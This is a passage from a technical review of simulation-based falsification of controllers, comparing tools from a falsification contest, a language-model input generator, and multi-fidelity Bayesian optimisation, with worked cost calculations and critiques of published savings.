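| NN with larger error, fixed | Not tested | 0 | GLLMPro, 10 at 170.1 | 10 at 534.0 |
| NNx, fixed | 8 at 457.1 | 10 at 143.7 | ARIsTEO, 10 at 141.5 | 10 at 165.3 |
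| SC, fixed | Not tested | 0 | None succeeded | No result |

With free inputs, FReaK performed far better than every other tool and was the only one to find failures on NNx and SC. Those two problems look unsolved in the 2026 tables only because the tables don't include FReaK.

The results are much closer with fixed inputs, which have three constant segments and so only three parameters. On NNx, ConBO-LS needed slightly fewer runs than FReaK and less than a third of the runs that random sampling needed in its eight successful searches. The median for ConBO-LS was 135 runs, so at least half of its searches found the failure after the initial points, at an input chosen using the model. This is the contest's best evidence for Bayesian optimisation on a neural controller. The ConBO-LS result on the basic NN requirement is weaker evidence, because the median was 83 runs and most of those failures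 were among the initial points.

ATheNA led on NN with fixed inputs because its developers studied each model and wrote an extra score by hand to steer the search. For NN, this score rewards a low target position at 20 seconds. Engineers who know their own system can do the same, but the result does not show how the tool would perform on a black box. The organisers' software also failed to confirm the NN results of ATheNA and ARIsTEO, although a manual check in 2025 supported that year's results.

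### Language models that propose the next input

In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues presented LLM-Falsifier, which prompts a language model for one new input at a time. The prompt contains the requirement in STL and the names and ranges of the inputs. It also lists the last ten inputs tried, each with its robustness, the moment that determined it, and some of the resulting output values. In the main test, they used gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with free inputs and at most 100 simulations per search.

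Measured against the 2025 contest results, it placed first in 14 of 21 cases, including two ties with FReaK. On six requirements, every search succeeded with a single simulation. For AT1, a smaller open model that they also tested gave the simple explanation that full throttle and no brake would exceed the speed limit. No numerical method could have had this information before its first run.

In a test with a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, a prompt with only numbered inputs and robustness values needed 25.2 runs on average to break AT1 and failed in one of ten searches. Adding the requirement and the signal names reduced the average to 1.4 runs, with no failed searches. But on CC5, a requirement for the line of five cars, the full prompt succeeded in only seven of ten searches, while the prompt with only numbers succeeded in all ten, after 12.0 runs on average.

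NNx is another exception. Even when the prompt omitted names and the requirement, the first run produced a failure every time. Without that information, the language model could not have worked out how to cause a failure, so its default first guess just happens to violate the requirement.

LLM-Falsifier did much worse on the other neural-controller problems. It found a violation of the basic NN requirement in one search out of ten, on run 97. The cap of 100 runs only partly explains this, because random sampling would have succeeded within that cap in about nine searches out of ten. LLM-Falsifier found no failure on the version with the larger error, on SC, or on two of the gear requirements, where the robustness tends to stay at fixed levels. A higher cap might have changed some of these results.

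The contest's models and requirements are also public and many years old. The language model may have seen them, or solutions to them, during training, so a private simulator would be a better test. The language model would lose much of its advantage if signals had uninformative names such as "x7" or "state_12".

The 2026 contest also had a language-model entry, GLLMPro. It uses the larger GPT-5 model to generate up to eight inputs at once and is allowed the full 1,500 runs. With fixed inputs, it broke the basic NN requirement in all ten searches, after an average of 158.2 runs. ConBO-LS needed about half as many, but GLLMPro also succeeded in every search on the version with the larger error, where ConBO-LS always failed. The two language-model results for NN are not directly comparable, because the inputs, models and run limits all differ.

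### How slow must a run be?

A guided search spends time choosing each run. Suppose it needs n_g runs and random sampling needs n_r, a simulation takes t seconds, and each choice takes m seconds. The guided search finishes sooner if

n_g (t + m) < n_r t

which is the same as

t > n_g m / (n_r − n_g)

For AT6b with free inputs, LLM-Falsifier needed 4.7 runs and random sampling needed 251.3. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report that LLM-Falsifier took 81.8 seconds per step on the transmission model. If running the language model takes up nearly all of that time, LLM-Falsifier is faster than random sampling once a simulation takes longer than about 1.6 seconds. On CC5, LLM-Falsifier needed 17.1 runs and random sampling needed 28.5. If the language model took the same time per step there, LLM-Falsifier would be faster only when a simulation took more than two minutes.

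The same calculation applies to a GP. On NNx with fixed inputs, ConBO-LS needed 143.7 runs and random sampling needed at least 457. If choosing each run with the GP took ten seconds, ConBO-LS would be faster for any simulation longer than 4.6 seconds. At ten minutes per simulation, ConBO-LS would take about 24 hours, compared with 76 hours for a successful random search.

### When to choose Bayesian optimisation

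A tester should start with random runs, since Bayesian optimisation needs some anyway. On 10 of the 22 fixed-input requirements, random sampling succeeded in every search and needed no more than 75 runs on average. In the 2025 contest, random sampling beat every guided tool on CC5 with free inputs.

If the inputs have meaningful names, it also makes sense to ask a language model to suggest a few input values for the first runs. If these don't break the requirement, the results still help to fit the GP, and testing them takes only a few simulations.

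When the simulator records the whole state of the system and that state is a short list of numbers, FReaK or a similar tool is a better first choice than Bayesian optimisation. FReaK performed very well on the neural controllers. Such tools describe the system with linear equations, which is much harder to do for a driving simulator with other vehicles and a camera image. Bayesian optimisation needs only the environment parameters and the robustness, so a tester can use it even when the simulator provides nothing else.

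Bayesian optimisation is therefore most useful when runs take minutes, the first random runs find nothing, and the dynamics are too complicated to learn. The GP also works better with few parameters, although the contest results don't strongly support a particular limit. ConBO-LS did well with three parameters on NNx and five on the pacemaker, but it also beat random sampling on the line of five cars, where each input has 20 segments. If the simulator is slow, it is better to use far fewer than 100 initial runs.

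The contest's problems also differ from many tests of learned controllers. In nearly all of the contest's problems, the search is for an input signal that changes during the run, such as a throttle. Only the F-16 autopilot problem, which has three parameters, varies the starting conditions alone, making it closer to the cart-pole tests of Shahrooei and colleagues. ConBO-LS found a failure in every search on the F-16 problem, after 123.0 runs on average, so it used its model to choose only about 23 of them. FReaK needed a single run, and random sampling has no result.

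The contest counts each simulation as one run, whether it takes a second or an hour, and entrants could not choose between a fast simulator and a slower, more accurate one. The results therefore don't show how much time a tester could save by combining the two.

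## Combining cheap and accurate simulators in one search

Engineers often have both a fast, rough simulator and a slow, accurate one. Results from the rough simulator can show where an accurate run would be worth the time, though they can't establish whether a setting is a real failure. Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation uses both simulators in one search. A statistical model links their robustness values, and the acquisition function chooses the next setting and which simulator will run it.

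### What makes a simulator cheap

A simulator's running time depends mainly on how many steps it computes and how much work each step takes. Some changes that engineers make to an accurate simulator reduce the total work, while others only make the results less accurate. The examples below come from the 2024 tests by Shahrooei and colleagues.

| Change | Saves computing time? | Example |
|---|---|---|
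| Coarser time steps | Yes | Highway: simulation frequency of 11 instead of 15 |
| Shorter runs | Yes | Cart-pole: 150 steps instead of 450 |
| Fewer other agents | Yes | Highway: 23 cars on the road instead of 25 |
| Simpler physics | Usually | Lunar lander: no wind or turbulence |
| A fitted approximation of the simulator | Yes, once there are enough accurate runs to fit it | None |
| Noisy or rounded sensor readings | No | Cart-pole: positions with random errors |
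| Different forces or driver behaviour | No | Cart-pole: a push of 10 instead of 20 |

Cruder sensors save time when they replace sensors that are slow to simulate. For example, a simulator that gives the controller a list of nearby objects doesn't have to render a camera image. But adding noise to positions that the simulator has already computed saves no time. In their 2022 tests, Shahrooei and colleagues made one low-fidelity simulator by adding noise to the accurate one and another by rounding its values to two decimal places. They assumed that an accurate run took five times as much computing time as a low-fidelity one, although neither change would have made the simulator faster.

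The type of change also affects which errors to expect. If a condition must always hold, a shorter run can hide failures but can't create any, because it leaves out moments when the margin might have been lower. If the condition only has to hold eventually, a shorter run can create failures, because the system has less time to reach its goal.

Noise tends to create false failures. Suppose a cart stays at 0.5, its position limit is 1, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.25. There is a 97% chance that at least one of 150 readings will be over the limit, and a tester who computes the margin from these readings would then record a failure.

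A learned controller can also behave differently in the cheap simulator. The cart-pole controller was trained with pushes twice as strong as those in the cheap simulator, so it may fail there only because it was never trained with the weaker pushes.

### Spurious counterexamples and missed failures

The braking car also has a simulator that takes less compute to run. This simulator leaves out the half-second delay, which makes the car look safer, and it limits deceleration to 5 m/s², which makes the car look more dangerous on dry roads.

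| Speed and friction | Cheap robustness | Accurate robustness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s, 0.6 | −12.5 m | −15.6 m | Both simulators show the failure |
| 24 m/s, 0.9 | −7.6 m | +5.4 m | Spurious counterexample |
| 20 m/s, 0.45 | +4.7 m | −5.3 m | Missed failure |

Over the full ranges of speed and friction, about 19% of the fast simulator's failures are spurious counterexamples, which do not occur in the accurate simulator. The fast simulator also misses about 25% of the failures that occur in the accurate one.

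One run in the accurate simulator is enough to show that a counterexample is spurious. Failures that the less accurate simulator misses are a more serious problem, because a tester who searches in that simulator and reruns only the failures found there will never find them.

### A model that links the two simulators

The usual model treats the accurate robustness as a scaled version of the cheap robustness plus a correction:

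ρ_accurate(e) = η ρ_cheap(e) + gap(e)

The constant η sets how strongly the accurate result follows the cheap one. The cheap robustness has a GP with kernel k_c, and the gap has a separate GP with kernel k_g, which the model assumes is independent of the first. These assumptions give the covariances between any two runs:

| Pair of runs | Covariance |
|---|---|
| Cheap at e, cheap at e′ | k_c(e, e′) |
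| Cheap at e, accurate at e′ | η k_c(e, e′) |
| Accurate at e, accurate at e′ | η² k_c(e, e′) + k_g(e, e′) |

The second row allows a cheap run to improve predictions of accurate results. With η = 1, a prior standard deviation of 20 m for the cheap robustness and 5 m for the gap, the two simulators' results at the same setting have a correlation of 0.97. If the gap's standard deviation is also 20 m, the correlation drops to 0.71. Given these covariances, the program can apply the ordinary GP formulas to all the runs together. For three simulators, the model links each one to the next most accurate.

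Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed this model in 2000 to predict the output of slow computer programs. It assumes that once the cheap result at a setting is known, cheap results at other settings add no information about the accurate result at that setting. *Recursive co-kriging model for Design of Computer experiments* (Le Gratiet, 2012) states this assumption precisely. It doesn't quite hold for the braking car. At friction 0.45, the accurate simulator gives the same margin at 20 m/s as the cheap one gives at 22.1 m/s, so the cheap run at the higher speed is informative about the accurate run at the lower speed. The gap can account for the difference, but the model needs more runs of the accurate simulator to learn it.

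Inanlouganji, Yaghoubi and colleagues used several simulators in falsification before Shahrooei and colleagues did. Their 2019 paper, *Falsification of cyber-physical systems through multi-fidelity stochastic optimization*, presented a Bayesian optimiser that used models of different complexity to falsify slow simulation models.

### What one cheap run adds

Suppose the tester has run both simulators at 15 and 20 m/s, with friction fixed at 0.6. The cheap simulator gives margins of 27.5 and 10.0 m, and the accurate one gives 23.4 and 6.0 m, so the gaps (accurate minus cheap) are −4.1 and −4.0 m. The tester might simply assume that the gap stays near −4 m. At 25 m/s the cheap simulator gives −12.5 m, so the tester would predict −16.5 m for the accurate one, which actually gives −15.6 m.

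The linked model also states how uncertain its prediction is. Take η = 1, a length scale of 5 m/s for both GPs, and prior standard deviations of 20 m for the cheap robustness and 5 m for the gap. The uncertainty about the accurate result comes from two sources:

s²_accurate(e) = η² s²_cheap(e) + s²_gap(e)

| At 25 m/s | Predicted accurate robustness | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cheap run | −3.6 m | 15.2 m |
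| After the cheap run | −14.3 m | 3.7 m |

Before the cheap run, 94% of the variance comes from not knowing its result. The run removes that variance and raises the estimated chance of a failure from 59% to more than 99.9%. The remaining 3.7 m is uncertainty about the gap, which another cheap run would not reduce, so the next run at this speed should be in the accurate simulator. *Kriging-based sequential design strategies using fast cross-validation techniques* (2012) bases the choice of simulator on the same split, using each accuracy level's contribution to the prediction error together with the ratio of running times.

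### Why the gap depends on the setting

A constant correction of −4 m works at friction 0.6 but not elsewhere, where it can give the margin the wrong sign. For the car at 24 m/s and friction 0.9, it would change the cheap simulator's margin from −7.6 to −11.6 m, although the true margin is +5.4 m. For the car at 20 m/s and friction 0.45, it would predict +0.7 m, but the true margin is −5.3 m.

Changing η would not solve this either. At 24 m/s, the cheap simulator gives a margin of −7.6 m at friction 0.6 and at friction 0.9, because its limit on deceleration applies in both cases. The accurate simulator gives −10.9 m and +5.4 m. A formula that uses only the cheap result would give the same answer for both, so the correction must also depend on friction.

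At 24 m/s, the gap is −12 m for friction below 0.51, then rises steadily to +13 m at friction 0.9. The model can learn this only from accurate runs at several friction values. If all the accurate runs were at 0.6, the model would predict a gap of about −4 m at nearby friction values and return to the gap's prior mean further away.

A tester who knows what the cheap simulator omits can build this into the prior mean of the gap. The omitted delay lowers the braking margin by 0.5v, so a prior mean of −0.5v accounts for the entire gap on slippery roads, and the model has to learn only the effect of the deceleration limit. Le Gratiet's version of the model allows prior means of this kind and also lets η vary with the setting.

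### Choosing the starting runs

The starting data are nested when every setting run in the accurate simulator is also run in the cheap one. For example, the tester might run 20 settings in the cheap simulator and five of those again in the accurate one. Shahrooei and colleagues reverse this definition in their 2022 paper, describing the cheap settings as a subset of the accurate ones, but state it correctly in their 2024 paper.

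Nesting lets the tester measure the gap directly at each of the five settings. Le Gratiet points out that the model doesn't require nesting, but that it makes the parameters easier to estimate. Le Gratiet also proves that, with nested data, fitting the cheap and accurate levels one after the other gives the same predictions as one large calculation. For 200 runs at each level, this takes about a quarter of the computation, although the saving hardly matters when simulations take minutes.

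Without nesting, the program has to estimate some of the cheap results. *On Some Tunable Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization Frameworks* (Manoj, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025) uses the cheap model's predicted mean wherever there is no cheap run, so the gap between the cheap and accurate results includes that model's error. If an accurate run takes 20 times as much compute as a cheap one, adding the missing cheap run increases the compute for that setting by only 5%, so it is usually worth doing during the search as well as at the start.

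### Choosing the setting and the simulator together

With two simulators, entropy search aims to locate the accurate one's minimum. The program computes how much a run in each simulator should reveal about that location and divides it by the cost of the run:

(e, i) = argmax αᵢ(e) / λᵢ

Here i is the simulator, αᵢ(e) is the expected drop in entropy from running setting e in it, and λᵢ is the compute a run takes. Without dividing by λᵢ, the accurate simulator would always be chosen, because its results give more information about its own minimum.

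Suppose an accurate run would reduce the entropy by 0.69 and a cheap run by 0.20. If the accurate run takes five times as much compute, it reduces the entropy by 0.14 for each cheap run's worth of compute, so the cheap run is the better choice. If it takes three times as much, the reduction is 0.23 and the accurate run is better. The balance also shifts during the search, because each additional cheap run adds less information, until the remaining uncertainty is mostly about the gap between the two simulators.

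Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) developed this rule in *Virtual vs. Real* to tune a controller for a real cart and pole. The physical machine served as the accurate simulator. A test on it took 30 seconds, compared with about one second for a simulation. They used the linked model with η fixed at 1. Over ten repetitions, the combined search needed 2.7 physical tests and 11.9 simulations on average, whereas entropy search on the machine alone needed 3.5 physical tests.

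The number of physical tests therefore fell by 23%, but the total testing time fell by only about 12%, from 105 to 93 seconds. The combined search also found better controllers. It always found one that kept the pole balanced, while the search on the machine alone failed in four of ten repetitions. These numbers are small, and tuning a controller is a different task from finding its failures, but the method of choosing between sources is the same.

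Shahrooei and colleagues use the rule for falsification. A search with two simulators goes like this:

1. Run a set of starting settings in the cheap simulator and some of the same settings in the accurate one.
2. Fit the linked model to all the results, including η, the length scales and the size of the gap.
3. For each candidate setting, compute the expected information from each simulator and divide it by the cost.
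4. Run the setting and simulator with the highest score.
5. Compute the robustness and add it to the data, labelled with the simulator that produced it.
6. If the robustness is negative, record the setting and the simulator. A failure in the cheap simulator is only a candidate until an accurate run confirms it.
7. Stop if the budget is spent. Otherwise go back to step 2.

A limit on computing time is more useful here than a limit on the number of runs, because 200 runs of the fast simulator can take much less time than 200 runs of the accurate one.

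The two simulators also need separate noise terms, which Marco and colleagues include in their model. If the cheap simulator is noisy and the accurate one is deterministic, a shared noise term would give too much weight to the cheap simulator's results and too little to the accurate one's.

### How to measure the cost ratio

In place of the assumed ratio of five, the 2024 paper by Shahrooei and colleagues calculates a ratio from measurements:

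λ_accurate / λ_cheap = (t_accurate / t_cheap) × s

Here t is the time each simulator takes to run the same experiment, averaged over ten experiments. The factor s is the average cosine similarity of ten pairs of trajectories. To compute each similarity, the program treats the two trajectories as vectors and divides their dot product by the product of their magnitudes. Trajectories with the same shape have a similarity of 1.

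Suppose an accurate run takes 20 seconds and a cheap run takes one. The cost ratio is 18 if the similarity is 0.9, but only 10 if it is 0.5. The search therefore assigns a less faithful cheap simulator a higher relative cost, even though its running time is the same. This counts accuracy twice, because the linked model already gives a poor cheap simulator a large gap, which reduces the information its runs provide.

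Cosine similarity is also a poor measure of whether two simulators agree about safety. At 24 m/s and friction 0.9, the car crashes in the cheap simulator but stops with 5.4 m to spare in the accurate one. If the trajectories list the car's position after each of the first five seconds, their similarity is still 0.994. Both lists of positions rise and then level off, and where they level off has little effect on the similarity. The similarity would be a perfect 1 if every position in the cheap simulator were twice the correct value.

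The time ratio alone is a better choice, since the model accounts for accuracy separately. Marco and colleagues note that setting the penalty for using the faster simulator too high may lead to more physical tests than necessary, but that the search still finds the best settings.

The published ratios are 27.2 for the roundabout, 20.8 for the cart-pole, 14.5 for the highway, 4.5 for the lunar lander and 2.6 for the merge. Some of these are hard to explain. Because the similarity cannot exceed 1, the accurate highway simulator must have taken at least 14.5 times as long as the less accurate one. The listed differences are a simulation frequency of 15 instead of 11, two more cars, and less sensor noise, which would account for a factor of only about 1.6 even if computation grew with the square of the number of cars. One possible explanation is that runs in the less accurate simulator more often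 ended early in a collision. A tester who measures a surprisingly high ratio should check how long the episodes lasted before relying on it.

### Other ways to choose the simulator

Expected improvement also has a version for several simulators. Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024), in *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, compute it as a product:

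score = expected improvement in the accurate simulator × correlation × cost ratio

The correlation is between the model's predictions for the candidate simulator and for the accurate one at that setting. For the accurate simulator, the last two factors are both 1. The rule therefore selects a cheap run at a given setting whenever the correlation exceeds one divided by the cost ratio, which is 0.05 for a cost ratio of 20. If the gap has a standard deviation of 3.7 m, as in the braking example, the rule selects cheap runs until the model's standard deviation for the cheap result falls to about 0.2 m. This can waste many runs on details of the cheap simulator.

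Manoj and colleagues propose a simpler rule. The program first chooses a setting using only the model of the accurate simulator. It then runs the accurate simulator if there is already a cheap run close to that setting, and the cheap simulator if there isn't. "Close" means within a distance equal to the cost of a cheap run divided by the cost of an accurate one, so if an accurate run costs 20 times as much, the distance is 0.05. In their tests on chemical reaction models, this rule gave consistent control over the number of accurate runs and still found good solutions efficiently. A tester who wants only one failure could combine the rule with the probability that the accurate robustness is negative. With many parameters, though, hardly any two settings are that close, so nearly every accurate run would first need a cheap run nearby.

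Manoj and colleagues also tested a rule that uses the cheap simulator until the uncertainty about its result at the chosen setting falls below a threshold. This rule needs a bound on how far the two simulators can differ. For the braking car the difference reaches 14.6 m, so a bound that holds everywhere is a poor guide to the difference at any particular setting. If the bound is unknown, the program estimates the difference at each setting from the two models' predictions, which are unreliable early in the search.

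### Nonlinear links between simulators

The linear link can be too simple, as Shahrooei and colleagues acknowledge. A nonlinear version gives the cheap result to the model as an additional input:

ρ_accurate(e) = g(e, ρ_cheap(e))

The function g has its own GP, which helps when the relationship between the simulators changes with the low-fidelity result. For example, the low-fidelity simulator might reproduce near misses well but exaggerate serious crashes. According to Shahrooei and colleagues, such models can't make a prediction without low-fidelity results, and they often assume that the simulators have no noise.

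*Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Errington and colleagues, 2026) compared linear and nonlinear links on nine test problems. It also tested eleven neural-network models. Each learns from the less accurate data, then uses a second network to correct its predictions with the accurate data. The linear GP did best on two smooth functions of two variables. On one of them, its best solution was 0.07 from the true optimum on average, compared with 0.43 for the best neural network.

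The order reversed on four problems of choosing molecules or materials. In the most extreme case, a search among 608 porous materials, the linear GP ended 6.55 from the optimum and the best neural network 0.41. A nonlinear link and two other changes to the GP helped little, with results between 4.9 and 6.0. Lee and colleagues say the GPs did poorly because they assume the function is equally smooth everywhere.

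A learned controller that switches between actions also violates that assumption, so a tester whose linked GP predicts badly should probably reconsider the kernel before adding a nonlinear link. But Lee and colleagues did not test controllers, and the neural networks' advantage may come partly from features of chemical data. In one problem, the low-fidelity data were almost useless, with an R² of 0.02, but the best neural network still beat the GP. It did so by modelling the accurate results better, and combining the two sources contributed little.

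### When a cheap simulator makes the search worse

Sabanza-Gil and colleagues measured how much budget a second, less accurate source saved compared with ordinary Bayesian optimisation. On two test functions, they first used a second source that took a tenth as much budget per evaluation as the accurate one. Its R² was above 0.9, meaning that a straight-line fit to its results explained over 90% of the variation in the accurate ones. The combined search reached the target result with up to 53% less budget on one function and 33% less on the other. When they raised the second source's budget per evaluation to half that of the accurate one and lowered its R² below 0.75, the combined search used about 7% and 11% more budget than the ordinary one.

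The loss was greater in a test on choosing molecules. With a cost ratio of six and an R² of 0.99, the combined search saved up to 56%. With a cost ratio of two and an R² of 0.49, Sabanza-Gil and colleagues gave the version based on expected improvement the score they use for a search that never reaches the target. The version based on entropy still saved 7%. At a cost ratio of two, ten uninformative cheap runs use as much of the budget as five accurate runs.

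Their rule of thumb is to use a second source only if it costs less than a tenth as much as the accurate one and has an R² above 0.8. *Applying Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Chemistry* (2024) also found that the correlation had to be surprisingly high, and the cost surprisingly low, before the cheap source helped. These limits aren't strict, since Shahrooei and colleagues report a large saving on the lunar lander with a cost ratio of only 4.5.

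A high R² doesn't guarantee that the simulators produce the same failures, because it measures agreement over the whole range of margins, including comfortable ones that don't matter to the tester. For the braking car, R² is a little under 0.9, so the cheap simulator passes that part of the rule but still misses a quarter of the real failures.

Lee and colleagues investigated this difference by testing 126 combinations of overall R² and agreement on the ten best candidates, varying the two separately. The standard linked GP fell further behind the neural networks as agreement on the best candidates decreased. When that agreement stayed the same, changing R² had little effect. In falsification, the "best" candidates are the settings with the lowest robustness, so a low-fidelity simulator should at least rank the dangerous settings correctly.

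Nested starting data make this easy to check. The tester can compare which settings have the lowest margins in each simulator and count how often the margins differ in sign. It is also worth predicting each accurate result from the other runs, with and without the cheap results. If the cheap results don't reduce the prediction errors, the tester should continue with the accurate simulator alone.

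## What the multi-fidelity experiments show about cost

Most of the evidence on whether using a low-fidelity simulator lowers the cost of falsification comes from two papers by Shahrooei and colleagues, published in 2022 and 2024. Both report that searching with several simulators finds failures at a lower cost than Bayesian optimisation in the accurate simulator alone. The reduction in the 2024 paper ranges from under 3% to 70%. Neither paper makes clear whether the cost includes rerunning the low-fidelity simulator's failures to confirm them, which can determine whether the cost falls at all.

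### The first tests, in 2022

In 2022, Shahrooei and colleagues tested controllers on three small tasks, which were balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and landing a lunar lander. The lander had to stay horizontally close to the landing pad, tilt by less than 45 degrees and rotate at less than 0.2 radians per second. Each search had 25 to 35 runs, and the comparisons used 15 random seeds.

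The experiments compared three methods: a search using two simulators, Bayesian optimisation in the accurate simulator alone, and random sampling. The less accurate simulator was the accurate one with added noise or rounding, and was assumed to cost a fifth as much to run. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is for noise and the second for rounding.

| Task | Cut in accurate runs | Worst robustness, combined search | Worst robustness, accurate-only search | Worst robustness, random sampling |
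|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 20%, 10% | −0.102, −0.102 | −0.099 | −0.098 |
| Car on a hill | 24%, 12% | −0.054, −0.054 | −0.051 | −0.042 |
| Lunar lander | 23%, 20% | −0.36, −0.49 | −0.55 | −0.29 |

Total computing time falls by a smaller percentage than the number of accurate runs, because the less accurate runs that replace them also take time. If 20% of the accurate runs are replaced, and each replacement is counted as taking a fifth as long, the total falls by 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. Across the whole table, the calculated reduction is between 8% and 19%. The real reduction was probably zero, because neither noise nor rounding saves computing time.

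On the cart-pole, the methods found almost equally severe failures, and even random sampling came within 5% of the best result. The choice of method made a large difference only on the lander, where the accurate-only search found the most severe failures. That search had as many runs as the combined search, but all of them were at high fidelity, so its budget was about a fifth larger.

The 2024 paper describes these results differently, stating that for the same cost the combined search found 3.31 times as many counterexamples as the accurate-only search on the cart-pole and 1.5 times as many on the lander. With a cost only 16% lower, the combined search would also have to find about 2.8 times as many failures per run to reach a factor of 3.31. Accurate runs may instead have fallen *to* about 20% of the total, not *by* 20%. The search would then have cost 36% as much, which gives a factor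 of 2.8 without any increase in failures per run. In the 2024 cart-pole test with two simulators, accurate runs made up 23% of the total, which is also close to 20%.

### Five tasks and a third simulator

In their 2024 paper, Shahrooei and colleagues kept the cart-pole and the lander and added three driving tasks (highway, merge and roundabout). They also added a simulator of medium accuracy. Each search had 200 runs after the starting data. They did 750 searches per method, in five batches of 150.

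The cost ratios below come from measured running times, adjusted for how similar the trajectories are.

| Task | Accurate run ÷ cheap run | Accurate run ÷ middle run | Two simulators: accurate, cheap runs | Three simulators: accurate, middle, cheap runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 20.8 | 2.7 | 23%, 77% | 23%, 27%, 50% |
| Lunar lander | 4.5 | 2.0 | 27%, 73% | 29%, 31%, 40% |
| Highway | 14.5 | 3.8 | 11%, 89% | 9%, 18%, 73% |
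| Merge | 2.6 | 1.2 | 8%, 92% | 50%, 31%, 19% |
| Roundabout | 27.2 | 4.6 | 13%, 87% | 14%, 9%, 77% |

This time, failures found in the less accurate simulators were rerun in the accurate one. Reliability is the share of all reported failures, including those found directly in the accurate simulator, that were real. The last two columns give the reported saving per confirmed failure compared with the search that used only the accurate simulator.

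| Task | Reliability, cheap simulator alone | Reliability, two simulators | Reliability, three simulators | Saving, two simulators | Saving, three simulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 34% | 59% | 64% | 32.4% | 49.5% |
| Lunar lander | 64% | 94% | 94% | 65% | 69% |
| Highway | 11% | 26% | 23% | 26% | 18% |
| Merge | 60% | 94% | 81% | 2.7% (as printed) | 58% (as printed) |
| Roundabout | 19% | 66% | 74% | 70% | 61% |

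Reliability rose in every task, but part of the increase is automatic, because a failure in the high-fidelity simulator is real by definition. Suppose that on the highway a run was equally likely to fail in either simulator, and that 11% of failures in the low-fidelity simulator were real. The share of runs in the high-fidelity simulator was also 11%, and those runs alone would raise overall reliability to 21%, even if the search got no better at finding real failures. The actual figure was 26%. On the merge, the same calculation gives 63%, but the actual figure was 94%, so the search did more than add a few high-fidelity runs.

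The lander's high reliability may come from its starting position, which varied by up to 0.5 to either side, while the 2022 paper gives the permitted range as 0.1 to either side. If the variation applies to the starting position and the limit stayed the same, four-fifths of those positions break the requirement before the controller acts, and these failures appear in any simulator, however crude.

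### Checking the savings against the run shares

The run shares and cost ratios determine the average cost of a run. For the cart-pole with two simulators, in units of one accurate run, it is

0.233 + 0.767 / 20.8 ≈ 0.27

A run of the combined search cost 73% less than a run of the accurate-only search, but the reported saving per failure is 32.4%, so the combined search must have found fewer confirmed failures per run. Dividing its relative cost per run by its relative cost per failure gives 0.27 / 0.676 ≈ 0.40, or about 40% as many as the accurate-only search. The table gives the same calculation for every task, assuming that the published costs exclude the confirmation reruns.

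| Task | Cost per run, two simulators | Cost per run, three simulators | Confirmed failures per run relative to accurate-only, two simulators | The same, three simulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Lunar lander | 0.43 | 0.53 | 1.24 | 1.72 |
| Highway | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Merge, savings as printed | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 1.98 |
| Merge, savings exchanged | 0.44 | 0.83 | 1.04 | 0.86 |
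| Roundabout | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

In the highway experiment, a low-fidelity run took only a sixth as much computation as an accurate one, but the search found less than a quarter as many real failures per run, which cancelled most of the saving.

The printed figures for the merge task are inconsistent. In the three-simulator search, half of the runs used the accurate simulator and another 31% used one that cost almost as much, so the average run cost 83% as much as an accurate one. The reported 58% saving would therefore require almost twice as many confirmed failures per run as the accurate-only search found, but the paper reports that the accurate-only search found more failures than either combined search.

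Swapping the two savings removes most of the conflict and fits the paper's remark that, on the merge, the cost with three simulators was close to that of the accurate-only search. The 58% therefore almost certainly belongs to two simulators and the 2.7% to three. The paper says the same of the cart-pole, but the savings it prints there are larger with three simulators, so that pair is uncertain too.

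Even so, some of the merge results are hard to explain. Only 13% of the middle simulator's failures were real when it was used alone, compared with 60% for the lowest-fidelity one, even though the middle simulator's settings were closer to those of the accurate simulator. Testers should measure a simulator's reliability rather than infer it from similar settings.

Adding the third simulator reduced the saving on the highway, the roundabout and, if the merge savings are swapped, the merge. It increased the saving slightly on the lander and, if the printed order is right, more clearly on the cart-pole. These results only weakly support building a third simulator. The case is weakest when the middle simulator takes nearly as much computation as the accurate one, as it did on the merge.

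### Where searches in the accurate simulator found more

With 200 runs each, the search that used only the accurate simulator found more confirmed failures than the combined searches on every task except the lander. This is as expected, because all of its runs were accurate and the search took longer. On the cart-pole, 200 runs of the two-simulator search took as long as 54 accurate runs. A tester limited by the number of runs rather than by time would do better with the accurate simulator alone on most of these tasks.

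Shahrooei and colleagues also tested two methods that use only the accurate simulator. TuRBO, which searches a small region around the best setting, found the most failures on the cart-pole, the highway and the merge. On the highway it also had a lower cost per failure than the three-simulator search. Shahrooei and colleagues attribute this to two things: TuRBO suits a problem with nine environment parameters, and the three-simulator search made only a small share of its runs on the accurate simulator.

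πBO, which favours settings that an engineer suspects, found the most failures on the lander. Its prior favoured the edges of the ranges, where the lander may start outside its permitted zone.

These results suggest using the linked model of both simulators inside a trust region, a combination that neither paper tested. The combined search in the paper covered the whole space, so its comparison with TuRBO does not separate the effect of using a low-fidelity simulator from the effect of searching locally.

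### The cost of one confirmed failure

A cheap failure costs more than the cheap run that found it, because the tester also has to rerun the setting in the accurate simulator. The full cost depends on five quantities:

- a, the share of the search's runs in the accurate simulator
- r, the cost of an accurate run divided by the cost of a cheap one
- h_a, the share of accurate runs that fail
- h_c, the share of cheap runs that fail
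- q, the share of cheap failures that are real

Unlike the reliability in the 2024 paper, q excludes failures that the search found directly in the accurate simulator. In units of one accurate run, the cost per confirmed failure is

C = [a + (1 − a)/r + (1 − a)h_c] / [a h_a + (1 − a)h_c q]

The numerator adds up the high-fidelity runs, the low-fidelity runs and the reruns. The denominator counts the real failures found with either simulator. A search that uses only the high-fidelity simulator needs 1/h₀ runs per failure on average, where h₀ is the fraction of its runs that fail.

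Two hypothetical searches each use 50 high-fidelity runs and 150 low-fidelity runs, and each high-fidelity run takes 20 times as much compute as a low-fidelity one. In the first search, failures are rare and the low-fidelity simulator is fairly reliable. In the second, failures are common and most of the failures found in the low-fidelity simulator are spurious.

| | Rare failures, q = 60% | Common failures, q = 20% |
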